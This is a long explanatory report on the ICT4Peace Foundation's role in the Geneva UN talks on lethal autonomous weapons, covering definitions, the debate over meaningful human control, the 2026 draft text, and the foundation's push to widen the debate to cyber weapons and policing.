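# The ICT4Peace Foundation at the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons

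## What are the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, and what is ICT4Peace?

The ICT4Peace Foundation is a small Swiss organisation that works on the peaceful use of information technology, mainly on rules for how states behave in cyberspace. From 2017 it also took part in the United Nations talks in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). These weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention once a person has switched them on. States have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and still disagree about whether they need new law.

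### The treaty and its consensus rule

The CCW is a framework treaty from 1980. The convention itself contains general provisions, and its five protocols contain the bans and restrictions, each for one kind of weapon. They cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war. Binding rules on autonomous weapons would most naturally become a sixth protocol. The convention is part of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, and its protocols apply IHL's general principles to particular weapons.

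The CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, meaning a proposal passes if nobody objects. Any single country can block an agreement, as ABC News noted in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), and whatever does pass tends to be limited to what the least willing country will accept. Campaigners have long suspected some governments of using the rule to stall. The case for the rule is that it keeps the main military powers in the talks. A treaty without the United States, Russia and Israel would leave some of the states best able to build these weapons free to do so. But states have negotiated outside the CCW before, producing the treaties against anti-personnel mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008). Some observers now want the same for autonomous weapons, according to Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*.

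### From informal meetings to a rolling text

In 2013 the parties asked their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts on the subject. France, which had pushed for the meeting, presided over it in May 2014, and Germany presided over the next two, in 2015 and 2016. *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy* (2016), an essay by a participant, records that attendance rose from 87 states to 95 over the three years. The 2016 meeting was the first to agree on recommendations, including a move to a formal process. That December the parties' review conference set up the Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS (GGE on LAWS).

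Any party may take part in the group, which is also open to other states, international organisations and NGOs. It first met from 13 to 17 November 2017 under Ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill of India. The group cannot make law, but it writes reports, also by consensus, and the parties decide what to do with them.

In 2018 the group drew up a list of possible guiding principles, among them that IHL applies to LAWS and that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. In 2019 it added a principle on the interaction between human and machine, and the parties endorsed the list that November. The principles bind no one. As Digital Watch, in *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, recounts, delegations also put four options on the table in 2018:

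- a legally binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations;
- a political declaration;
- more discussion of human-machine interaction and of how existing law applies;
- no further legal measures, on the view that IHL already suffices.

They have argued over much the same options ever since. The group failed to agree on substantive recommendations in its 2020 round, and in 2021 it could not even agree on how to describe its discussions.

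In 2023 the parties tried a different approach. They asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", so the group would write the content first and leave open whether it would become a treaty. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group from 2024 to 2026, proposed a working draft, called the rolling text, and revised it from session to session. The last two sessions took place from 2 to 6 March and from 31 August to 4 September 2026, and on the final day the group adopted its report by consensus. In an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, in den Bosch calls the result "monumental". In the same discussion, Austria's delegate complains that a few delegations forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were removed. In November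 the review conference agreed to keep working on an instrument until 2028, but did not settle whether it would be binding.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva-based guardian of IHL, defines an autonomous weapon as one that can perform the critical functions of selecting and attacking targets without human intervention. The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 of 2012 defines it in nearly the same words, as a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive also sorts weapons by the operator's role, with separate categories for systems that a person supervises and can halt, and for "semi-autonomous" weapons, which attack only targets a person has chosen.

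Some warships carry a missile-defence gun that detects incoming missiles by radar and classifies the threat by computer. In automatic mode, the gun then fires while the crew watches. Both the ICRC and the Pentagon define it as an autonomous weapon, and the Pentagon classes it as supervised. The Pentagon's directive requires other autonomous weapons to pass a special review by senior officials, but it exempts systems that defend crewed ships and bases against very fast attacks. The ICRC wants to know how people control the gun, a question the Pentagon has largely settled for itself.

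France's 2016 definition did not cover the gun. It limited LAWS to mobile systems that adapted to their surroundings and had no link of any kind to the chain of command. No such weapon existed, so a ban on LAWS in that sense would not remove anything from any arsenal. The ICRC's wider definition covers systems that navies have used for decades, which is why *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy* predicted that advanced militaries would refuse to discuss them in detail. But a wide definition need not lead to a wide ban. The ICRC did not object to the existing defensive systems as such. It examined them because it expected future weapons to develop from them, perhaps through a software change that no one could see from outside.

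The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its version of 18 December 2025, is closer to the ICRC's position. It defines a LAWS as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks. A weapon still fits this description if an operator set the target parameters beforehand, or if it only damages objects or injures people. On its face this includes the ship's gun, though the draft also allows states to exclude certain types of system later. At a consultation in January 2026, described in Acheson's *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (2026), the chair acknowledged concerns that the word "identify" would narrow the definition, but some observers found his remedy inadequate. They were presumably thinking of a weapon that fires at a heat signature without identifying anything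 in the fuller sense.

### Human control, in war and outside it

Much of the argument is about the phrase "meaningful human control", which the British NGO Article 36 coined in 2013. The group is named after Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which obliges states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful (a weapons review). At the first CCW meeting in May 2014, the NGO urged delegates to concentrate on human control over individual attacks. It argued in *Autonomous weapons, meaningful human control and the CCW* that every state has an interest in how people deliberate over force, whereas only a few may ever own the advanced technology. Austria, Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland spoke strongly for human control over individual attacks. The chair's draft report used the phrase "meaningful human control" and noted that some delegations wanted further study.

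"Meaningful human control" roughly means that people must understand and influence each use of force enough to be responsible for it. Nobody has settled how much is enough. France called the phrase vague and contradictory, since a weapon under such control would not be autonomous by France's definition. The United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is not much more precise.

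By December 2025 the draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". States should, for example, limit the types of target a system can attack on its own, as well as the duration, area and number of attacks. They should also ensure that someone can deactivate the system in time and that it cannot significantly alter its mission by learning in the field. A commander can set these limits before launch, so the draft does not require a person to approve each shot. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate put on record that the final text's references to control and judgment create no legal standard beyond existing IHL.

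Which body of law applies matters as much as the wording. IHL lets a soldier attack enemy combatants because they are combatants, even if they are asleep. Its limits are distinction (attack only combatants and military objectives), proportionality (do not cause civilian harm that is excessive for the military advantage expected) and precaution (take feasible steps to spare civilians). International human rights law (IHRL) governs the use of force outside armed conflict, such as policing, and permits far less. A police officer may kill only to protect life against an imminent threat, and only when lesser means would not work. A machine that recognises the outline of a tank in an empty desert might conceivably satisfy IHL, but it is much harder to see how a machine could judge whether a particular man in a street is about to kill somebody, as IHRL would require.

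The CCW is part of international humanitarian law, so police use of autonomous weapons falls largely outside its talks. In 2016 Egypt, Switzerland and Ireland argued that lethality should not be part of the definition, which would have brought in non-lethal systems that police might use. *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy* treats this as a manoeuvre to move the subject to bodies more favourable to a ban, such as the UN Human Rights Council. That reading comes from a critic of a preventive ban. Whatever the motive, the three states' argument holds, because a police robot that fires rubber bullets still uses force on people.

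### ICT4Peace and the Zurich Hub

Daniel Stauffacher, a former Swiss ambassador, launched ICT4Peace as a project in December 2003, while working on the UN's World Summit on the Information Society for the Swiss government. ICT stands for information and communication technologies. According to ICT4Peace's *History*, Stauffacher also proposed the paragraph in the summit's 2005 Tunis Commitment on using technology to prevent conflict. The project became a foundation in Geneva in spring 2006, with Maria Cattaui and Alain Modoux as co-founders. The Geneva Internet Platform's profile, *ICT for Peace Foundation*, gives the year as 2007.

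Most of its work since then has concerned cyber norms, which are rules of restraint that states accept without a treaty, such as not attacking one another's critical infrastructure. By its own account, ICT4Peace began its programme on such norms in 2009 and called for a code of conduct on cyber conflict in 2011 (ICT4Peace, 2020). In 2014 it began training diplomats and officials, starting in Bogotá with more than 50 people from 26 Latin American countries. It also advised the UN's experts on cyber security and held a workshop for them in Geneva in February 2017 (ICT4Peace, 2017). Their group was also called a "Group of Governmental Experts", but it is separate from the one on LAWS. The foundation therefore had long experience of UN diplomacy when it joined the weapons talks, though nearly all of it was on another subject.

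The foundation's size is hard to determine because neither ICT4Peace's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) nor its *2025 Annual Report* (2026) gives a budget or staff count, though the Swiss federal government supervises the foundation and receives its audited results each year. The later report mentions Swiss foreign ministry money for an online toolkit and British money for a paper on cyber law, so governments finance at least some of its projects. Neither report mentions autonomous weapons. By December 2026, the foundation's web page on the subject, *Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS) and UN GGE Geneva*, opened with items on extreme AI risks and the AI summit due in Geneva in 2027.

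ICT4Peace did much of its work on LAWS through the Zurich Hub for Ethics and Technology. It helped launch the hub in October 2016 as a place where engineers, ethicists, lawyers, companies and officials could discuss machine learning and robotics. The hub's members came from the University of Zurich, the technical university ETH Zurich, firms such as Microsoft and IBM, and several Swiss foundations. All seven members of the core team listed on the hub's *About* page hold a post or advisory role at ICT4Peace, including Stauffacher, who founded the hub and is president of the foundation.

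The two also shared their research on autonomous weapons, so it makes little sense to count them as independent voices on the subject. ICT4Peace's *Invitation* (2017) to a Zurich seminar announced that the foundation's adviser Regina Surber would present "the Foundation's and the ZHET's" current work on LAWS. ZHET is the Zurich Hub for Ethics and Technology. Stauffacher's letter in the Hub's *ZHET congratulates ETH Zurich on its launching of the ETH AI Center* (2020) credited the Hub with publications on "AI, LAWS and Peace Time Threats". ICT4Peace lists a 2018 paper on that subject as its own.

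### What an NGO can do at the talks

NGOs attend the CCW as observers, so their objections do not block a consensus. They can speak when the chair gives them the floor. On 4 March 2026, for example, Jennifer Menninger spoke to the expert group about the draft's section on accountability on behalf of Stop Killer Robots, the international coalition that campaigns for a treaty (Stop Killer Robots, *Box V*, 2026). NGOs can also circulate papers, and in den Bosch included observers among those whose working papers and textual suggestions had helped the group.

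Side events are panels or briefings held alongside the official meeting, with no standing in the negotiations. On 3 March 2026 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and Canada's defence department held one from 09:00 to 09:50 on responsible procurement of military AI, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026* (2026). Such events let an organisation speak to diplomats for about an hour and raise matters that are not on the agenda.

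A chair who wants observers' views can also ask for them between sessions, as in den Bosch did that January. Several observers asked him to turn recommendations on legal reviews, testing and training into obligations. They could do no more than ask, because only states can insist on a change. The hardest bargaining may also move out of the public sessions. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes delegates at the November conference rewriting the key sentence on a screen in a closed-door meeting until 3:30 a.m.

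## What did ICT4Peace do at the talks, and what did it say about human control?

ICT4Peace took part in at least three sessions of the expert group, in November 2017, April 2018 and March 2019. Two of its advisers, Regina Surber and Emanuel Teicher, wrote about the talks, and both found broad support for some form of human control over weapons. Teicher suspected that such control contradicts the idea of an autonomous weapon. Surber thought the group should stop pressing for a definition of these weapons and instead ask whether people want to keep technology under control at all.

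### Attendance from 2014 to 2026

ICT4Peace is first documented as attending the talks in November 2017, at the expert group's first session. According to the foundation, Surber, Teicher and Stauffacher took part. It is unclear whether anyone from ICT4Peace went to the informal meetings of 2014 to 2016. NGOs could register, and nine spoke in the opening debate of May 2014, according to Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2014), written for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (now Stop Killer Robots). Teicher's *Nations debate autonomous weapons systems* (2017), his report on the November session, mentions the informal meetings but not any attendance by the foundation. A late start would make sense, because the Zurich Hub opened only in October 2016.

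The foundation and the hub attended the talks together from 9 to 13 April 2018 and presented Surber's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a paper she had finished that February. It is unclear from ICT4Peace's brief notice whether they presented it in the plenary, at a side event or by handing out copies. The foundation reported an emerging consensus that people must keep control over the use of LAWS, and referred readers to a Human Rights Watch statement for details.

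Surber and Teicher represented ICT4Peace again at the talks from 25 to 29 March 2019, and the foundation also took part in a side-event panel that month. The foundation does not mention making a plenary statement in any of its accounts of the three sessions.

It is uncertain whether ICT4Peace attended in August 2018 or at any session after March 2019. For the two sessions of 2026, the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) lists working papers by states, the ICRC and the Human Flag Association, and side events by several NGOs and research institutes, but nothing by ICT4Peace. UNODA's web page does not name the participants, so someone from the foundation could still have attended.

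By then the foundation was working on a different part of AI policy. On 14 September 2026, ten days after the expert group's last session ended, Stauffacher published an opinion piece in the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* on the extreme risks of AI and what Switzerland should do about them. In November he gave a speech on similar themes at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, China. ICT4Peace posted both on its web page about autonomous weapons.

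### Teicher's report on the 2017 session

Eighty-six countries attended the November 2017 session. Much of the public attention went to *Slaughterbots*, a seven-minute film in which swarms of small drones identify people by their faces and kill them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had prepared it, and campaigners showed it at a side event.

At the meeting, Teicher found delegates still arguing about the basics. Some states were tired of debating what an autonomous weapon is, and saw other states' insistence on a definition as a kind of filibuster. Everyone agreed that LAWS must comply with IHL, but not on whether a machine could do so. They also disagreed about accountability. Some feared that nobody would be liable for an unlawful attack by a machine. Others replied that the people who develop, buy and deploy the weapons can be held accountable under existing law.

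On human control, Teicher reported an understanding among delegates that some human involvement is desirable, partly for ethical reasons. They had not settled how much, or at which stages of the targeting cycle (the steps from finding a target to striking it), and Teicher concluded that the group had "run in circles". Wareham had already described meaningful human control as the main common ground at the 2014 meeting, so three years of talks had confirmed the principle without making it much more precise.

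### Whether control contradicts autonomy

Teicher also said that human control "appears to contradict the principle of autonomy", but did not elaborate. He presumably meant that an autonomous weapon attacks without human intervention, so a weapon under human control is not autonomous.

That follows only if control means intervening while the weapon selects and strikes its target. Teicher's own report contains a counterexample, a working definition proposed by the Netherlands of a weapon that selects and engages targets by itself, but only targets that match criteria set beforehand. A person decides to deploy it, knowing that nobody can stop the attack after launch. People therefore control the weapon before launch, and it operates autonomously afterwards. The US delegation had made a related point in 2014, telling the meeting, according to Wareham, that weapons do not make decisions. People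 set the criteria, and the machine compares what its sensors detect with those criteria.

Suppose a commander sends a munition to attack one type of air-defence radar in a ten-kilometre-wide stretch of desert over the next twenty minutes. The munition's software selects which radar to strike and when. The commander has decided what it may hit, where and for how long, and can check beforehand that no civilians are nearby. It seems reasonable to say both that this weapon is autonomous and that the commander controls it.

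But such limits work only while the commander's information about the area is still accurate. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that temporarily carries military personnel. The bus may be a lawful target when the commander sets the criteria but no longer be one when the weapon strikes. This risk is much lower with tanks, warships and military radars, which are military objectives by nature. It presumably grows with the time and area the commander allows. If a weapon can search for targets for a week across half a country, the commander can no longer foresee much of what it will hit.

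So Teicher's remark is logically flawed, but it reflects a real trade-off. Each extra hour or kilometre that a weapon operates autonomously reduces human control, and in 2017 delegates had not agreed how much control they were willing to lose.

### The dispute over the term in 2019

In a note for ICT4Peace dated 4 April 2019, Surber wrote that a majority of governments at the March session agreed on the need for human control over a weapon's critical functions, which she listed as detecting, selecting, tracking and attacking. This was weaker than the emerging consensus the foundation had reported a year earlier. African delegations, however, were largely absent from the debate. Surber thought this might be because a UN expert group on weapons in outer space was meeting at the same time.

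Resistance to the term "human control" came from what Surber called "militarily significant" states, a phrase from the CCW's preamble. Arguably, she wrote, these were the United States, the United Kingdom, Russia, Israel, South Korea and Australia. She recorded different reasons for four of them:

- The United States objected that people interpret "human control" in divergent ways. It was also sceptical about defining "human supervision".
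- Russia argued that notions of human control are subjective and politicise the discussion. It also wanted each state to decide how much oversight its own weapons need.
- Israel likewise wanted to leave the level of oversight to individual states.
- Australia understood control more broadly than most states did, and so saw little use in the term for the group's work.

Surber wrote that objecting to human control "can also be regarded as a tactic" to slow the debate and avoid an outcome document, and she attributed this stance to all six states. She inferred this motive and quoted no delegate in support of it, and she recorded no specific objection to the term from the United Kingdom or South Korea.

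The suspicion was plausible, since some delegates had already complained of a filibuster in 2017. But the United States preferred its own phrase about human judgment, so it had reason to resist a rival one whether or not it wanted delay. Later events suggest that the United States and Russia objected much less to the word "control" than to its becoming law. In March 2026 both still opposed any new legally binding instrument, ThePrint reported, but that September none of the six blocked a text that refers to control.

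### Surber's argument against defining autonomy

Surber's 2018 paper goes further than either report on the talks and also argues for a wider agenda. Its argument about control begins with the word "autonomous", which has no agreed meaning in engineering. In the loosest sense, the word covers anything a machine does without human intervention, including a toaster ejecting a slice of bread. In a narrower sense, a system is autonomous if it can change its behaviour in response to events that nobody anticipated. Surber's examples are a self-driving car in a traffic jam, a therapy chatbot and Israel's Iron Dome missile defence. Some experts avoid choosing between these definitions and speak of degrees of autonomy.

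Surber prefers another reading of "autonomous", which she took from an interview with the researcher Dirk Helbing. On this reading, people call a machine autonomous when they can hardly intervene in what it does, and the word describes the outcome of a process for which a human "cannot or does not want to bear responsibility". She draws support from philosophy, where an autonomous person governs herself and therefore answers for what she does. Engineers who call a machine autonomous borrow the idea of self-government, but the machine cannot take on the responsibility that goes with it. The people who built or used the machine can then use the word as an excuse.

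Her next premise is that nothing forces people to give up control in this way. She puts deep learning at the centre of modern autonomous technology. In deep learning, software learns patterns from large amounts of data, and people often cannot work out why it produced a particular result. But she argues that engineers choose to build systems with this potential, and that they could set standards that keep them safe. Iron Dome is an odd example here, since Israel first deployed it in 2011, before deep learning was in wide use.

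Surber concluded from this that a definition could do harm, because diplomats who treat autonomy as a measurable property of machines may overlook the human decision to hand over control. She wrote that a premature agreement on a definition in the expert group "would probably hide this trend". She advised the international community to ask whether it still wants technology to be a controllable tool, but doubted that the expert group was the right place for that question. She saw principles for responsible AI research as a first step, and attached eleven existing lists of them to the paper.

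The premise about choice is the most persuasive part of this argument, because talk of what autonomous weapons "will do" makes it easy to forget that somebody has to order, design and buy them. But a government could not use Surber's understanding of autonomy to work out which weapons a rule covers. She says that any intentionally harmful use of technology may count as an autonomous weapon if nobody can trace the harm to a human "trigger". That would include an attack by a hacker who types every command by hand and hides the evidence. It might also exclude the automatic gun on a warship if the captain accepts responsibility for whatever it shoots.

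Surber partly conceded the point in the same chapter, where she called a common understanding of the subject "crucial" for reaching agreement. Her objection may be mostly to settling on a definition too early. Research principles don't need a precise boundary between weapons, but a state that ignores them breaks no law.

### Definition and control in the 2026 text

A treaty does need that boundary, because if states cannot tell which weapons a rule covers, they cannot reliably comply with it or show that others have broken it. In August 2026 the ICRC called the draft's definition "the foundation for all subsequent provisions" and urged states not to narrow it.

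The text that the expert group adopted that September defines LAWS, though the chair called the definition a "working characterization". Paragraph 25 describes weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with fatal results, without a human operator intervening. Aurel Sari discusses the characterization in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law.

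According to a United Nations transcript, the chair told delegates that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or primary function. A gun built to shoot down missiles would presumably count if it could also kill people in this way. The chair's explanation implies an exception for weapons that attack a specific group of targets, such as one formation that personnel have identified themselves. The munition in the desert would not qualify for this exception, because its software chooses among all radars of a certain type.

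Earlier drafts used the phrase "integrated combination", which the NGO Article 36 (2025) feared could imply a single physical unit, although in practice the functions may be spread over several. A later version referred to "functionally integrated" components, and the final wording is "operating together". Sari argues that this may be too loose. A military weather station can send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so under the earlier wording the station was not functionally integrated with the weapon. It is less clear that the final wording excludes such equipment. In a network of sensors and launchers, the combination that makes up the weapon may change from one attack to the next, and states might have to include many ordinary components in their weapons reviews. The chair maintained that the change in wording did not alter the meaning.

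Surber anticipated part of this difficulty in her paper. She pointed out that a remotely controlled drone and an autonomous one may differ only in their software, so they can't be told apart from the outside. A definition based on capability can deal with that problem. The definition also didn't have the effect she feared, at least in the text itself, because the group dealt with human control separately, in paragraph 36.

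The November 2024 version of the rules included a ban on using LAWS that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement, according to Digital Watch. In a joint paper to the CCW (November 2025), a group of states welcomed "growing convergence" around that concept. But the December version contained only positive obligations to maintain control. In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked for an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack such control, and added that the exact term mattered less. A ban would directly rule out a weapon that nobody could control under any circumstances, whereas an obligation to maintain control leaves room to argue about each use.

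The chair also moved the requirement for control from the section on existing IHL to the one on rules specific to LAWS, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, which follows the talks for civil society. On its face, the move makes control look more like a new rule and less like an existing IHL requirement.

At the final session, paragraph 36 of the draft still treated control largely as a set of practical limits on each use. Bonnie Docherty, in Human Rights Watch's statement to that session, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), also pointed to a responsible chain of command and a rule that only a human may change the targets or mission parameters. The draft still required people to be able to deactivate or neutralise the system. This goes beyond the Dutch proposal of 2017, because a weapon that nobody can stop after launch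 would fail the requirement however narrow its other limits.

Docherty also wanted the word "human" attached to both "judgment" and "control", but during the session the wording became "control and human judgment". Another United Nations transcript shows that Greece's delegate preferred the original wording but accepted the change because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. Turkey's delegate stated for the record that the references to control do not require constant, direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. On that reading, a weapon can be both autonomous and under human control, but how much control is enough remains an open question, as it was when Teicher wrote in 2017.

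The draft also dealt with software that nobody can explain, which was one of Surber's worries. The ICRC pointed to paragraph 39(c), which required the operation of LAWS to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. A commander may limit an attack to military radars, but that limit is of little use if the software sometimes mistakes a civilian radar for a military one and its designers cannot work out why.

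## Why did ICT4Peace want the debate to reach beyond the battlefield?

ICT4Peace thought the Geneva talks dealt with only a small part of the danger. The kind of software that lets a weapon select its own targets can also break into a computer network, pick suspects out of a crowd or spread false news, and little of that falls under the CCW. Surber called this shared capacity "autonomous technology" (AT) and described it as the essence of LAWS.

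The foundation was making this case by the day the expert group first met in Geneva, 13 November 2017. Surber was due to lecture at ETH Zurich that day, and in its notice for the lecture ICT4Peace named autonomous cyber weapons and police use as "missing key aspects" of the UN discussion. Two weeks later she set out the argument in a five-page paper, and in February 2018 she expanded it into the paper that the foundation took to the April session.

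### What the talks left out

An autonomous cyber weapon is a program that finds and exploits flaws in other people's computers without a person directing each step. Surber's example was MonsterMind, a US programme that could supposedly detect cyberattacks and block them automatically. Edward Snowden, the former intelligence contractor, alleged that it might also strike back by itself, and warned that an error could start a war. A 2016 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, offers firmer evidence of what such software could do. Machines were challenged to find and patch flawed code within seconds, a job that usually took months, while looking for weaknesses in their opponents' systems.

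Both examples appear in Vignard's 2017 paper for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), which Surber cited. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* describes two sets of UN talks with almost no contact between them. The expert groups on cyber security had 15 to 25 member states, admitted no observers, and never discussed meaningful human control or weapons reviews. The group on LAWS was open to NGOs but concentrated on physical weapons. Different officials followed each subject, usually from different sections of their foreign ministries. ICT4Peace was unusual in working on both. It also knew that the latest cyber group had ended without agreement in June 2017, so the weapons talks may have looked like the better place to raise autonomous software.

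Police use was an older concern. Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, put autonomous weapons on the agenda of the UN Human Rights Council in May 2013. The University of Pretoria's *Prof Christof Heyns placed the issue of autonomous weapon systems* (2014) describes a debate about law enforcement as well as war. In October 2014 Heyns gave the General Assembly examples of armed drones on sale to police and private security firms for controlling demonstrations, guarding buildings and hunting escapees, according to Scoop. The next month Austria, Ireland and Sierra Leone spoke at the CCW in favour of a parallel debate in bodies such as the Human Rights Council, Reaching Critical Will reported.

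Surber drew on Heyns to argue that police often end up using military technology, and that the CCW does not cover such use because it is based on IHL. She also cited Maya Brehm's 2017 study for the Geneva Academy, a law institute, which examined autonomous weapons under both IHL and human rights law. In 2018 Surber wrote that law enforcement already used increasingly autonomous weapons. Her examples included a small armed robot from Israel and pepper-spraying drones that Indian police had bought. These examples show that there was a market for armed robots outside war, but not that the robots selected their own targets.

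Surber's remaining complaint was that the talks did not cover misuse by non-state actors. According to her, the chair told delegates on 14 November 2017 that it lay outside the mandate. She pointed to a January 2018 attack on Russian bases in Syria by more than a dozen drones, which Russia blamed on Turkish-backed rebels. She called the drones autonomous but gave no evidence that they selected their own targets rather than flying to preset coordinates.

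The legal gap is also narrower than she suggested. A 2001 amendment extends the CCW's rules to rebel groups in civil wars, at least in countries that have accepted it. The convention does little to restrain a criminal gang or a lone terrorist in peacetime.

### One technology under three sets of rules

Suppose an army buys a small drone whose software finds people carrying rifles and shoots them. In a war, IHL allows the army to use it against enemy fighters, but not if it would also shoot civilians or soldiers trying to surrender. The CCW's expert group is the natural UN forum for this case.

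The city police then buy the same model, load it with rubber bullets and fly it over a demonstration. There is no war, so IHRL applies. Carrying a rifle does not by itself make someone a lawful target, and officers may use only as much force as that person's conduct requires. Heyns said that even a remotely piloted drone "can hardly do what police officers are supposed to do", which includes helping people who need it. The Human Rights Council would deal with this case. A CCW protocol might not cover the police drone, both because nobody is using it in an armed conflict and because the definition the expert group adopted in 2026 requires fatal results.

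Finally, the army replaces the drone with a program that searches an enemy's networks for a flaw and uses it to cut the power to a radar station. During a war, IHL still applies, at least if the program causes physical damage. States disagree about whether IHL covers operations that only disable a system temporarily. In peacetime, the main legal questions are whether the intrusion amounts to a use of force under the UN Charter and whether it breaks the cyber norms that states have accepted. The obvious UN forum would have been an expert group on cyber security, but none was meeting in early 2018.

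Surber objected to this division because all three cases rely on similar software. But there are good reasons for the rules to differ. A limit on the area and duration of an attack, of the kind later included in the CCW draft, makes sense for a drone on a battlefield but would be far too permissive for one above a crowd, where the police must justify force against each person. "Area" hardly applies to the network program, since a flaw in one computer may exist in thousands of others around the world.

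### The peace-time threats

In 2017 Surber outlined three "peace-time threats", which involve no weapons. She added evidence in 2018, some of it much stronger than the rest.

Mass disinformation was the best-documented risk. Bots were already spreading false news on social media, researchers at the chipmaker Nvidia had generated highly realistic fake images, and Adobe had demonstrated a program that could add new words to a recording of somebody's voice. Surber predicted that software might run such campaigns by itself and that courts might stop accepting video as evidence. She also wrote, citing only a single media interview, that deceptive bots already outnumbered honest ones. The general forecast has held up well, because anyone can now produce fake speech and video cheaply, although courts still accept recordings.

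The evidence on automated profiling was more mixed. Russia and China had installed facial recognition in public cameras, and Surber wrote that they used it to track potential criminals and dissidents. She later cited Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that picked up Nazi views from its users within 24 hours, to show that software can absorb prejudice from its data. She feared that an algorithm alone would decide who counts as a criminal, perhaps before anybody had committed a crime, and so reverse the presumption of innocence. No country she described had gone that far, but her fear had some basis, since some American courts already used software to estimate whether defendants would reoffend.

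Surber speculated that a health insurer's software might decide who gets treatment when resources run short, and conceded that this "may yet be a dystopian idea". Her main real-world example was a rating system for citizens that China was testing. She suggested that such ratings could one day inform decisions about limiting the population. She described no case of a government or insurer rationing care or limiting the population in these ways.

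The weakest item in the paper is 5G radiation, which she classed as something people might combine with autonomous technology to cause harm, rather than as a peace-time threat. She listed it alongside engineered viruses and molecular nanotechnology, and admitted that there were no current examples of such combinations. For the health risk she cited a 2016 newspaper article about a slight increase in tumours among male rats exposed to mobile-phone radiation. That experiment used older types of signal and could not show that anyone might turn 5G into a weapon. Stauffacher's slides, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, repeat the list with a question mark at the end.

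Surber gave more support for the biological part of the list. She described how DNA synthesis might soon let people build any virus whose genetic sequence they know, and how cheaper tools could let non-state groups do the same. But autonomous technology has only a small role in that danger. The only link she suggested was that autonomous systems could spread the pathogen, an idea she took from her interview with Dirk Helbing.

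### The recommendations of 2018

Surber ended the 2018 paper with eight recommendations. Two of them would have changed who deals with autonomous technology at the UN:

- a UN body for technology, which would discuss the security implications of AI, biotechnology, nanotechnology and 5G, set principles for responsible research and ensure that researchers comply;
- wider international discussions that would include autonomous cyber weapons, possibly in the expert group on LAWS, and police use, possibly in the Human Rights Council.

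She also wanted a single UN policy on emerging technologies, national ministers for technology, and a debate about who owns the source code of autonomous systems. She argued that this code must be public so that legislatures can discuss it. That is reasonable for software that profiles citizens, but an army that published its targeting code would help its enemies find flaws in it.

The suggestion about policing is the most convincing. The Human Rights Council already deals with the law that governs the police, and it can pass a resolution by majority vote. Moving the subject there would not set back the weapons talks. Heyns had been asking for much the same thing. His 2014 report, *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, called on the Council to remain engaged with autonomous weapons, and in 2016 he warned that people would lack protection if the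 Council ignored the use of these weapons in law enforcement.

Adding cyber weapons to the expert group's agenda is harder to defend. In the same paper, Surber called the CCW forum "unsuitable", because of its structure and limited mandate, for the broad question of whether people accept technology they cannot control. Cyber weapons fit the forum better because they are weapons and armies may use them in war, so her two positions don't quite contradict each other. But she had also suggested that the group might be unable to understand the technology fully, which is a reason not to give it more software to discuss.

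Vignard drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts, arguing that the two discussions "should not be merged". Unlike physical weapons, cyber operations raise questions about what "territory" and "armed attack" mean under the UN Charter. The Pentagon had already left cyber systems out of its 2012 directive on autonomous weapons for a practical reason. According to people familiar with the drafting, including them would have delayed a policy it urgently needed.

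A delay of that kind would be worse in a body that needs consensus. In November 2026 the CCW's parties were discussing LAWS alone, and Løvold reports that a clear majority initially backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. Russia still blocked the conference's agenda on the Monday, and by Thursday evening all the operative parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. An Associated Press report in Arab News also attributed the weak result to Russian opposition. Even a forum already stuck on a narrow subject has something to lose from a wider one, because cyber weapons would give more states a reason to object and give those that want delay another subject on which to seek it.

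Surber wanted the proposed UN body to supervise research in several unrelated fields, but she did not explain how it would inspect laboratories or what it could do to a company that refused to cooperate. By the following year she was asking for something closer to a purely advisory body, a much smaller request.

### The panel of March 2019

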